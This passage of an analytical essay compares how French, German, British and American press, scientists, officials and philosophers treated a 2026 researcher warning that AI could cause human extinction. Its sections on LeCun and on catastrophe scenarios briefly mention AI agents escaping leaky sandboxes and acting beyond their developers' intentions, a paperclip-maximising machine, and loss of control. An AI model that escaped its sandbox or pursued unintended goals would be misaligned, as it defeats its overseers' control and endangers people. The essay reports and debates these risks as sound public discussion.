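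Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that a third researcher, Samuel Marks, agreed that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad.

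Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning attracted so much more attention than similar earlier ones. This was probably partly because a current employee confirmed it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. Hubinger also gave a number, which fits into a headline more easily than an argument about training methods.

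Journalists followed a post on X in this case, although earlier French research, which Tsimpoukis cites, had found that most topics on social media follow the agenda of the mainstream press.

#### The first two days

On 9 September the French technology site Clubic reported the resignation in *Anthropic : un chercheur démissionne* (Rochefort, 2026), which described the predictions of Coxon's colleague as extremely worrying. The general-interest site Planet put the story in its society section. A day later the Journal du Geek reported the 10% estimate in *« L’IA pourrait tous nous tuer »* (Olivier, 2026). None of these sites introduced the warning as a publicity exercise.

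German coverage was just as direct. The news channel ntv ran *Wir glauben wirklich, dass KI alle Menschen töten könnte* (2026) ("We really believe that AI could kill all humans") in its business section, using Hubinger's own sentence as the headline. Within an hour, its sister broadcaster RTL had published *Anthropic-Forscher tritt zurück* (2026) with an identical summary.

In Britain, PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) led with the number, and the left-wing outlet Novara Media reported the warning without framing it sceptically. American journalists had better access to Coxon, who gave Axios an interview and, in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), compared the development of AI to the film "Terminator". The public broadcaster PBS published a plainer account, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*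 (2026), under science on its website.

Much of this similarity comes from shared copy. Una Hajdari's report for Euronews appeared in German as *„Spiel mit unserem Leben“* (2026) and, twenty seconds later, in French as *Un pari sur nos vies* (2026). The English version, *A gamble with our lives* (2026), added that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt trapped in a race.

News agencies have the same effect. Agence France-Presse, based in Paris, sent out a French dispatch on 9 September. The Quebec site Noovo Info published it as *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026), with a summary that gave Coxon's warning and his denial that it was marketing. Readers of that dispatch therefore saw a reply to the argument that such warnings are hype before they saw the argument itself.

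#### How the 10% changed on its way into headlines

Headline writers soon combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's warning. Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement about the next ten years, with no published calculation behind it. Coxon's warning referred to the end of the decade, about four years away, and included no probability.

The headline of Chauvin (2026), *Intelligence artificielle : elle pourrait détruire l'Humanité d'ici 10 ans*, attributes the ten-year period to the researcher who resigned. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, does much the same in English. The French opinion site Atlantico went further in *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026). It changed "more than 10%" to 10% and attributed the fears to Anthropic's "dirigeants" (leaders), although the text beneath the headline refers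 to researchers.

These slips in both languages each made the warning sound a little firmer or more official than it was. A French reader who saw only the Atlantico headline might well have been more frightened than an American who had read Hubinger's own words, even though the article went on to discuss how seriously to take the figure.

#### Doubts in the following weeks

Atlantico put that question to five French commentators on 10 September. Five days later, Begeek's *Le risque d'une IA hors de contrôle inquiète Anthropic* (2026) linked the warnings to Anthropic's possible stock market listing and suggested that talk of extinction drew attention away from more immediate risks. The French site Developpez framed its article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* around the American dispute between scientists and executives, contrasting LeCun's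 "engineering optimism" with the "alarmist" caution of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Both "alarmist" and the English "doomer", which Fortune used in its headline, imply that the fears are exaggerated.

Writers for American outlets raised the same doubts at the same time. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published on 14 September, Lennard (2026) argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The website Zeteo published two essays on consecutive days, one by the AI researcher Nate Soares supporting the warnings and one by Marx (2026) opposing them. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx argued that such predictions impress investors and that the greater threat is environmental.

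Scepticism also came from outside the left. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, published by VentureBeat, an American technology publication, Franzen (2026) wrote that he worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about AI wiping out the species. That is still a fear of catastrophe in the broad sense, which includes deaths through misuse.

In Germany, ntv followed its news report with an explainer, *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (Stoppel, 2026), which used a thought experiment about a superintelligence under the heading "fate as a paperclip". In the familiar version, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it uses up everything on Earth, including people, to do so. It does this because its goal leaves no room for human survival, not because it hates anyone. Sceptical arguments were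 also available in Germany, including the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's criticism of the donors behind the warnings.

In the United States, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said that experts generally worry about two broad ways this could happen. In France, Numerama's *L’IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?* (2026) examined five scenarios, including the paperclip machine, biological weapons and a nuclear war that AI helps to start. It suggested that the most credible danger might be the effect of unemployment, disinformation and division on society. The article came from The Conversation, where academics write for the public.

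This moves the reader from extinction to already familiar harms, which much of the French critical press had focused on since 2020. But Numerama's readers still learned about the more extreme scenarios. In this small sample, an article's date predicts its tone better than its country does. Reports from the first two days mostly repeated the warning, and most of the doubts came later.

### The argument that fear serves technology companies

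The fullest French statement of this scepticism is Clément Pouré's *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans*, published on 1 October 2026 in NVO, the CGT's magazine. The rest of its title is about why technology bosses want to frighten people. Pouré claims that research has repeatedly refuted the theory that AI could become powerful enough to endanger human existence, and that belief in the theory helps technology giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation.

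The first claim goes too far. Researchers disagree about loss of control, and even Uuk and colleagues, in their cautious review, called it weakly plausible. Nobody has refuted it, and a prediction about systems that do not yet exist would be hard to refute.

The second claim is about motives and effects, and it could be true whether or not AI is dangerous. It does not fit Coxon well. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value (*Scoop*, 2026). But Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic, and even a sincere warning can be useful to an employer.

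The researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca) that it is "demonstrably false" to call concerns about AI risk a "PR stunt", because they are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He accepted that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The age of the concerns shows that these companies did not invent them, but the companies could still benefit from them now.

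Pouré's argument fits the French left's established way of writing about AI. The CGT had already demanded, in its *Appel à une régulation démocratique de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), that AI serve the general interest and not only large technology companies. Yet Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in London in Prospect magazine, made almost the same argument, that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. Marx and Lennard had published their versions more than two weeks before NVO did, so left-wing Americans could already have read most of what NVO published for left-wing French readers.

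Not all of the CGT dismisses the warnings. In a statement at France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory assembly, the CGT group pointed out that thousands of scientists and developers were warning that AI is dangerous, and described AI as a weapon for imperialist policies and the far right. The group treated the scientists as allies in its case against the technology giants, whereas NVO treated their alarm as helping those companies.

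### Why scepticism in print did not calm the French

French respondents in the Politico poll were about as worried about extinction as Americans, and about as likely to call the warnings marketing. If French journalists had persuaded the public that the warnings were hype, French respondents should have been less worried and, in particular, more likely to call the warnings marketing.

One simple explanation is the timing of the poll. Begeek's article appeared on 15 September, the last day of the interviews, and the pieces in NVO and Numerama appeared more than two weeks later. People in France who had followed the story had mostly seen alarmed coverage when the interviews ended, although Atlantico's panel was an early exception. A second poll in late October might have shown whether the sceptics had any effect.

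Sceptical articles can also spread the fear they criticise. A journalist has to mention a 10% chance of extinction to dispute it, and the figure often appears in the headline, which is all many people read. The effect may be stronger on social media, where users share headlines without the argument below them.

French people had also met these ideas outside the press, on Facebook. Tsimpoukis found that texts about apocalyptic scenarios had been prominent there since 2016 and made up about 5% of the French-language material, some of which came from outside France. One post listed AI taking control alongside zombies and extraterrestrials. The pages that published such texts were mostly about mysticism and literature. Between 2020 and 2022, conspiracy theories, many of them about vaccines, made up over 9% of the material. People who got their picture of AI from such posts could fear extinction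 without having heard of Anthropic, and a calm editorial in Les Échos would be unlikely to reach them.

Tsimpoukis did not study YouTube or TikTok, where many younger people get their news, so the influence of French video channels remains unknown. Translated interviews and clips could have brought American warnings to French viewers without any French journalist deciding how to frame them.

The press explanation also fits Germany poorly. The reports on ntv and RTL were as alarming as any in France, yet Germans were less likely than the French to see a real risk of extinction. Two related broadcasters don't represent the whole German press, but there is no sign here that more alarming coverage makes the public more afraid.

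The press might still matter more to French officials than to French voters. Tsimpoukis chose the nine newspapers partly because they influence opinion leaders, and a minister who relied on them before 2022 would have read about AI mainly as a matter of investment, industry and competition with American companies. But much of that coverage repeated ministers' announcements, and the number of articles jumped after Macron presented his strategy in 2018, so the government seems to have influenced the newspapers at least as much as they influenced it.

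## Which scientists, official advisers and campaigners are heard

If French governments influenced the newspapers at least as much as the newspapers influenced them, ministers probably got their views on AI catastrophe elsewhere, most likely from the scientists they consulted. Warnings should have more influence in a country where respected experts make them, institutes pay people to study the risk and campaigners raise it with politicians, and less where the best-known scientists reject them. This explanation fits French officials fairly well, but not the French public, most of whom already wanted a pause in AI development in 2023, a year before France's main institute on the subject existed.

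### Yann LeCun's case against alarm

Yann LeCun is the best-known French AI scientist. He shared the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and has since disagreed with both about where their work is leading. He now says he has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Fortune).

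Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn mostly from text. LeCun thinks they are a dead end, because language is easy compared with the physical world. At Davos in January, he pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot (Fortune, 2026). He wants to build systems around a "world model", which predicts what will happen after an action. A robot with a world model could predict that pushing a cup further would knock it off the table, and do something else. Brown University (2026) quoted him as calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

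In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean site iNews24. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control people, and that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear because AI improves gradually in many separate fields. He also said that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to build than a jet aircraft.

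Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their developers intended. Sandboxes are the sealed-off environments in which developers run tests. A leak explains how an agent got out, but not why it did something harmful once outside, which is the part that worries safety researchers. Of the conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out, LeCun's explanation covers only the opportunity.

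His forecast about the pace of progress has held up badly. In 2024 he told Opecst, the French Parliament's science and technology office, that advances would soon become much smaller, comparing developers to people digging who would eventually hit granite. Opecst's *Où va l'IA* (2026) transcribes an April 2026 hearing at which the deputy Alexandre Sabatou recalled the image. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, told the same hearing that in some subjects chatbots had gone from primary-school to university level within a year. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computing research institute, said that in mathematics they had gone from student to researcher level.

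In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI merely reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. This is a big exception, because people write software to break into computer systems and to build better AI.

LeCun could be right that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, but that would not make such intelligence safe, and he is trying to build it another way. AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, has raised over a billion dollars to build systems that understand the physical world and plan their actions. If it succeeds, the limits of today's models will no longer be a reason for reassurance, and LeCun's case will depend on gradual progress and good safety standards.

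The money also gives him a reason to talk down language models, just as Anthropic's planned stock market listing gives its executives a reason to talk up their power. But he did not adopt his opinion to please investors. In 2023, while working for Meta, he was already calling people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers".

### The replies from Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in spring 2023 to speak openly. He said that AI might figure out how to kill people and that he was not sure anyone could solve the problem. Bengio endorsed a pause that spring, arguing that people understood very little about what could go wrong with very powerful systems. He has not softened his warnings since, saying in November 2026 that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

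Both men's arguments apply to any system that becomes very capable before people understand it, including one with a world model, so they don't depend on language models leading to superintelligence. Gradual progress is reassuring only if developers notice a dangerous tendency early and then stop, and a company racing its rivals may not.

The comparison with jets shows the disagreement most clearly. Engineers can set safety standards for an aircraft because they know why it flies and what makes it fail. Bengio complains that AI developers lack this kind of knowledge about their own systems. Gerbeau made a similar point at the April hearing, though he had not come to warn of catastrophe. He told the parliamentarians that researchers had made little progress on guarantees for AI models and were very far from being able to offer them.

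Bengio thinks the problem has a solution. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to design AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. In January, Fortune (2026) described his new optimism as striking.

Nationality does not explain why these scientists disagree. LeCun is French, but Bengio was born in Paris and works in French-speaking Montreal. One of the most dismissive voices in the French press this autumn was an American, Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer from Berkeley who now works at Inria in Paris. He called superintelligence a "science-fiction term" in an interview with the newspaper Libération (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

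Jordan objects to far-fetched ideas becoming the dominant discourse, though he does not mind people discussing them now and then. He thinks their dominance harms young people and the development of technology. He describes the alarmed employees of AI companies as naive 25-year-olds, many of them from the humanities, who resign to feel virtuous and already have their stock options. This description fits Jacob Coxon poorly, since he said he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, and it does not fit Hinton or Bengio at all. Jordan's more serious argument is that AI is an economic and social phenomenon, best judged by people who have built products for real users.

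### The government's AI commission of 2024

LeCun advised the French government directly as a member of a commission of 15 experts that the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed in September 2023. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive who later became the president's envoy for the Paris summit. The members included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised the company. Others came from Google, Renault, the software company Dassault Systèmes and the trade union CFDT. Several academics also sat on the commission, but no member was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk.

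Bouverot told parliamentarians that the commission had heard more than 600 people, according to an Assemblée nationale transcript. The speaker before her had called for less science fiction and more action.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission published its conclusions in March 2024, opening with a chapter called "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". It said people should not be afraid of AI but should be vigilant, as with any tool, and compared the fear to earlier fears that fast trains would blind their passengers. The commission argued that no AI could yet surpass humans at every task, let alone threaten humanity's existence. It considered such prospects "still hypothetical" and said they might never materialise, so they could not be the basis of policy.

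The commission seems not to have studied the warnings closely. It described the May 2023 extinction statement, but its footnote cites the pause letter from two months earlier.

The commission's arguments about the future resemble LeCun's. It expected machines to overtake people in "many, many areas", but gradually, and cited the repeated delays to self-driving cars as evidence of how hard the physical world is for machines. It did imagine a dystopia in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers lose their place and a few companies hold most of the power, but this did not include people losing control of AI.

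The commission, citing a study by the American research organisation RAND, thought that generative AI made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. It drew on the same study when it concluded that open models, which anyone can download and modify, posed no significant extra risk. The first judgement dated quickly, and by 2025 several companies were unsure enough about the risk of biological weapons to add safeguards to their new models.

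Though partly dismissive, the commission wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and spot new risks early. France now has a national institute for this, called Inésia.

Fourteen experts and five organisations backed a counter-report criticising the commission, but they had less reach because the commission reported to the government that had appointed it. Opecst then came to a view of the fears similar to the commission's. The Sénat's summary of the report that Opecst adopted in November 2024 calls the fears "not always justified" and says that some hopes were excessive too.

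Earlier warnings had come from inside the French establishment. David wrote *AI & Foresight* for the Institut Montaigne, a prominent Paris think tank, while Parliament was considering the military budget for 2024 to 2030. He argued that nobody knew the upper limit of the damage AI could do, through misuse or by accident, and that France should specialise in safety because it could not win a race with America and China. He contrasted the strict controls on laboratories that handle lethal pathogens with the near absence of rules for AI developers. The commission had access to this argument about six months before it reported, but used very little of it.

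### CeSIA, Pause IA and the parliamentary hearing

CeSIA, the Paris non-profit that commissioned the OpinionWay poll, was founded in 2024. Its head of advocacy, Arthur Grimonpont, who came from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, described CeSIA to Opecst as an independent centre of expertise. It teaches courses at the École normale supérieure and Sciences Po, two of the most prestigious French institutions, and the European Commission has hired it to assess the risk of manipulation by AI. CeSIA also launched an international call for "red lines" on AI, which twelve Nobel laureates signed. Pause IA, the French branch of the international PauseAI movement, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems.

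Grimonpont spoke mostly about subjects French politicians already cared about. He began with the recommendation algorithms of social networks, as an example of simple AI doing great damage when it serves the wrong goal. He then listed the four dangers that the EU's AI Act treats as systemic, so he could present loss of control as a category in European law rather than a Californian idea. He also said biosecurity experts thought current AI had already made an artificial pandemic five times as likely.

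He wanted the EU to enforce its existing laws on AI and online platforms, and he wanted public investment in AI to depend on systems being safe. He also called for a binding international treaty, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, to ban the most dangerous uses and capabilities. He told Opecst that Europe should set the world's standards rather than try to match American spending.

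The hearing showed that CeSIA had access to Opecst but found little agreement there. Opecst had invited nine speakers for its two round tables, and Grimonpont was the only one from an organisation devoted to safety. Senator Corinne Narassiguin, who had co-written Opecst's 2024 report, acknowledged that existential risks were still very present and that people had somewhat set them aside in favour of shorter-term risks, then asked about sovereignty.

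Opecst's president, the senator Stéphane Piednoir, supported safeguards against the plundering of personal data and breaches of copyright. He thought going further would be "illusoire" (illusory), because nobody could stop AI. He recalled a video about a paperclip factory that had made a strong impression on members in 2024, and Grimonpont told him that CeSIA had co-produced it. The roboticist Raja Chatila, a scientific adviser to Opecst, replied that the video showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature.

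The philosopher Daniel Andler, another of Opecst's advisers, told the meeting that everyone there knew about AI and supported its development, so they were likely to confirm one another's views. He was right about the guest list, since the speakers other than Grimonpont came from research institutes, a ministry and business associations. People from these bodies can take AI risk seriously, but they are unlikely to make extinction their main subject.

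### The safety field in the four countries

Britain had university institutes studying catastrophic risks from AI long before ChatGPT. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024, and Cambridge has had its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. The government now also studies these risks through its AI Security Institute.

The United States has most of the private money, much of it from donors with ties to effective altruism. Fortune lists some of these donors among the backers of LawZero, including the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The Gates Foundation, which is not an existential-risk funder, also supports it. LawZero is Canadian, so American philanthropy can build up the field in other countries. Constantin reported that LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic".

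France is much less well equipped than Britain. Inésia coordinates existing public bodies, including Inria and the national cybersecurity agency, while Britain hired a large new team. In Germany, comparable organisations include KIRA, a Berlin centre whose founder, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of the first *International AI Safety Report*. The British and American fields are older and larger, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody seems to have counted staff and budgets in the same way in all four countries.

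### What AI researchers worry about

Famous scientists may not be typical of their profession, so a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, classified 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse through error or bad judgement (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, with similar shares in universities and companies, which was fewer than the 5.1% who complained about hype.

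The question in Karanam's article asked only for people's greatest worry. Like YouGov's ranking of extinction threats, it missed anyone who took extinction seriously but feared something else more, so it cannot support the headline's suggestion that AI researchers are not concerned about extinction.

The categories also split up related answers. Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control, 2.0% about the development of advanced AI, 1.6% about safety in general and 1.0% about people losing their power to decide. With existential risk, these add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories. Some who named malicious use may have meant a pandemic rather than fraud.

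Surveys that ask researchers directly about catastrophe get very different results. David cites three surveys of people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which more than half thought there was a non-negligible chance that AI would cause irreversible global damage. He also cites a finding that 36% of researchers feared that decisions by AI could lead to a nuclear disaster.

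Karanam does not break down the UCL survey results by country, so they cannot show whether French researchers are calmer than British ones. A researcher's field may matter more than their country. Several of the doubters at the Opecst hearing work on robots or formal logic rather than language models. Chatila said that "reasoning" models only create an illusion of reasoning. Laurent Simon, who works on mathematical proof, compared them to a novelist writing out a character's thoughts. Jean Ponce, a specialist in computer vision and robotics who has worked with LeCun, thought AI needed alternatives to language models.

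People who build robots see machines fail at simple physical tasks every day, and may generalise from that. France is strong in robotics. If French experts are more sceptical on average, their field may be the reason, though a handful of speakers is too few to settle this. Someone can doubt that language models reason and still think they could do harm. Chatila, for example, asked whether human control would always be possible and called AI safety research very important.

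### Whether advocates create concern

Public concern about AI was already widespread in France before campaigners and institutes arrived, which suggests that they were not its main cause. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission cites a survey of 19,000 people in 15 countries, which Ipsos carried out for the insurer AXA in May and June 2023. It found that 68% of the French thought there should be a pause in the development of AI, compared with 74% of Americans and 79% of the Chinese. Independent campaign groups hardly exist in China, so they cannot explain why support for a pause was higher there than in the United States.

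If each country had about 1,270 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between France and America would be around 3.5 points, so America's six-point lead is probably real. America's larger AI safety field might explain some of that lead, but the effect would be small compared with the two-thirds of French respondents who wanted a pause. The pause letter was only a few weeks old when the poll was taken, and news of it had reached France without help from a French institute.

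Advocates could still have more influence on officials, who meet experts in person. But the United States has the most money for AI safety and some of the field's best-known organisations, and these have not been enough to get a general AI law through Congress.

Governments also choose which experts they listen to. In June 2023 Britain appointed Ian Hogarth to chair its new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth was an investor who had just published an essay urging a slower race to "God-like AI". Three months later France appointed LeCun and Mensch to a commission whose plan was meant to let the country "resolutely enter the international AI competition". Either government could have made the other's choice. Hinton and Bengio had already spoken out about the risks, and Hogarth came from finance, so Britain had not simply drawn on its older institutes at Oxford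 and Cambridge. The advisers probably reinforced French officials' calm about the risks, but the officials had appointed them to help France compete.

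## Philosophical traditions about technology and catastrophe

Philosophical traditions may influence which warnings officials take seriously, but they don't explain the differences between the four debates well. France and Germany both have famous philosophers of technology, while British and American writers did most to develop the idea that a machine could end humanity. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has argued since 2002 that people should treat catastrophe as their destiny in order to escape it, yet French officials dismissed the risk of catastrophe from AI. German environmentalists took up a book arguing that people should give more weight to the worse forecast, yet Germans fear extinction from AI less than the French do.

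### French critics and defenders of machines

Jacques Ellul, a sociologist and Protestant theologian, used "technique" to mean any method people adopt because it is the most efficient, from assembly lines to advertising. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, describes the features of technique under headings such as "Self-augmentation" and "The Autonomy of Technique". Ellul argued that each technical solution creates problems that only more technique can solve, so the system grows without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a bank might use AI to approve loans because its rivals do. Fraudsters then use AI to fake applications, and the bank buys more AI to catch them.

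Ellul's account fits the race between AI companies well because it explains how people can build something that worries them. But he thought people had already lost control, without any intelligent machine. Someone who agreed with him might respond to warnings about a future takeover by saying that people lost control decades ago.

Gilbert Simondon took almost the opposite view in 1958. In a passage that Perone quotes in a blog post on machine learning, he compared hostility to machines with xenophobia. He thought that people who understand how machines work can recognise the human thought in them, and he regarded the menacing robot as a fantasy. *Introduction to Simondon*, in the journal Radical Philosophy, describes his remedy as an education that would bring technology back into culture. But he did not approve of every technique. In *Culture and Technics*, a 1965 essay, he contrasted farmers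 who manage a plant's surroundings with breeders who push a species down paths that "lead nowhere".

Simondon's remedy for fear of technology is to understand how it works. This is harder with AI than with an engine because, as Bengio complains, developers' understanding of AI has gaps. If even the engineers lack this understanding, fear of AI may be reasonable.

Bernard Stiegler, who died in 2020, used the Greek word "pharmakon", which means both poison and remedy, to describe technology. In a dialogue by Plato, an inventor offers writing as an aid to memory, and a king objects that it will make people forgetful. A chatbot that drafts a student's essays raises a similar worry, since it saves time but may leave the student unable to write. Stiegler concluded that societies have to learn how to use each technology rather than simply accept or reject it. The philosopher Anne Alombert applies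 this idea to AI. Her *Pharmacologie de l’« intelligence artificielle »* (2025) calls for a study of the psychological and social disorders of digital life.

Other French critics worry about similar effects. The philosopher Éric Sadin sees generative AI as a very worrying turn in the human condition, and Libération (2025) described him as a prophet of doom to some and a clear-sighted whistleblower to others. Besnier, Besse and Duquesne complained in *Intelligence artificielle* that society was rushing ahead without asking about the risks, but insisted that AI is nothing like intelligence. In *À propos de l'IA*, the anti-technology collective Pièces et main d'œuvre listed AI's ravages after calling it mere machine calculation under a false name. The online review La Vie des idées (2025) called the idea of an approaching superintelligence a "mythology" and found it in the 2023 pause letter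 too.

Critics can therefore be strongly hostile to AI and still have contempt for the extinction warnings. A critic who thinks "intelligence" is an advertising slogan will naturally suspect that "superintelligence" is an even more exaggerated one. But a system without a humanlike mind can still pursue a goal that nobody intended, as the coin-collecting agent did.

### Anders, Jonas and Beck

Günther Anders, who fled the Nazis and later settled in Vienna, wrote mainly about the atomic bomb. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956) he argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. A crew can kill a hundred thousand people with one bomb, but nobody can grieve for that many. Anders called this mismatch the "Promethean gap" and thought it made people blind to the apocalypse.

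Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher who taught in New York, based a rule on the same fear. Theis (2019) writes in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* that Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979) resonated in Germany, where people were becoming aware of ecological and nuclear threats. The environmental movement adopted it as a standard work but read it selectively. The English edition, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, followed in 1984.

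Jonas observed that earlier moralists dealt with people who lived close together in space and time, and could take humanity's existence for granted. Because modern technology affects the whole planet and generations far in the future, he argued that people now have a duty to protect humanity's survival. He told them to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the lasting existence of genuine human life. He included the word "genuine" because he also wanted to protect human nature from distortion. His principle would therefore rule out a world in which machines kept people safe and well fed but managed them like pets.

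This duty requires people to know the distant effects of their actions, which is usually impossible. Jonas's answer is to give prophecies of doom more of a hearing than prophecies of salvation (Gabriel, 2018, *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, a University of Vienna handout of passages from the German edition). Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear", meaning that people discover what they value by imagining its loss.

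The bad forecast takes precedence because a society that wrongly accepts a technology may not survive, while one that wrongly rejects it loses some progress and can change its mind later. Jonas thought that people may stake everything to avert the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good. Even then, the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be the stake, according to a passage quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books.

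Philosophers have mostly criticized the foundations of this rule. Jonas wanted to prove, without relying on religion, that humanity ought to exist. Theis considers his appeal to metaphysics, with its implicit theology, the most problematic part of his ethics. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, also finds that Jonas did not establish the rational metaphysics he needed. Many people will accept his conclusion anyway, since few want humanity to end, and the argument about unequal mistakes does not depend on his proof.

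The sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risikogesellschaft* ("Risk Society") in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. He argued that modern societies increasingly distribute dangers they produce themselves, much as earlier societies distributed wealth. People cannot see or smell radiation, so they depend on experts to tell them whether they are in danger, and the experts often work for the industry responsible. Beck used the term "organised irresponsibility" for situations in which many people contribute to a danger and nobody answers for it. He saw private insurers' refusal to cover a danger as a practical sign that it had outgrown society's ability to manage it. Human extinction is the extreme case of an uninsurable danger, because nobody would survive to be compensated.

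### Dupuy's enlightened catastrophism

Dupuy, who has drawn on both Anders and Jonas, comes from the French engineering elite. A biographical note to his 2003 lecture in *Principe de précaution et de catastrophisme éclairé* lists him as a graduate of the École polytechnique and a senior member of the state's corps of mining engineers. He also taught at Stanford.

Dupuy thinks the main obstacle to preventing disasters is disbelief, so better information will not remove it. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he gave at Stanford in 2005, he cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a European war seemed both probable and impossible. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he adds an example from Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused until the very end to believe in the extermination. Levi quoted an old German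 saying that what is morally impossible cannot exist.

Dupuy argues that people find it hard to take a disaster seriously because they ordinarily picture time as a tree, in which the future branches at each decision and the disaster is only one branch. If they prevent it, the effort looks wasted because the disaster never happens. For example, engineers spent years fixing the millennium bug, a date fault that threatened to crash computers on 1 January 2000. When little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been a hoax.

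Dupuy proposes instead that people imagine the future as fixed and look back at the present from there, an approach he calls "projected time". The forecaster has to find a future that will still come true after everyone has heard the forecast and reacted to it. Dupuy's best example is French economic planning in the 1960s under Pierre Massé. The planners consulted widely and published a picture of the economy attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on. If a steelmaker believed the forecast for car production, it built a larger mill, which helped carmakers meet the forecast.

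The loop fails for a disaster, because a frightening and credible forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts, which makes the forecast false. Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident", so that people see the disaster as their fixed future, which they will avoid unless an accident happens. The chance of the accident, which he calls ε (epsilon), is tiny but cannot be zero, because if it were zero, people would no longer see the disaster in their future or fear it. A driver on a mountain road without a barrier takes the bends slowly because a fall is possible, and would speed up if it were impossible.

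This doctrine is strange, and Dupuy himself calls its ideas difficult. It explains how to take a known disaster seriously, but not how to recognise one. Dupuy thought that experts had already settled that question for climate change. They disagree about AI, so a French minister could accept everything Dupuy wrote and still conclude that AI was not the disaster to dread.

French writers on catastrophe also disagree with one another. Dupuy has quarrelled with the "collapsologists" Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens, who expect industrial civilisation to break down. Declerck and Macraigne (2025) conclude in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* that much of this quarrel rests on a misunderstanding. In *« Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement »*, an article on climate change, Dupuy (2022) suggests that people should perhaps fear a long downward spiral of misery more than one great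 catastrophe.

### Good, Bostrom and the arithmetic of extinction

In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing warned that people would feel "greatly humbled" by thinking machines even if they could keep the machines in check by switching them off at the right moments (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

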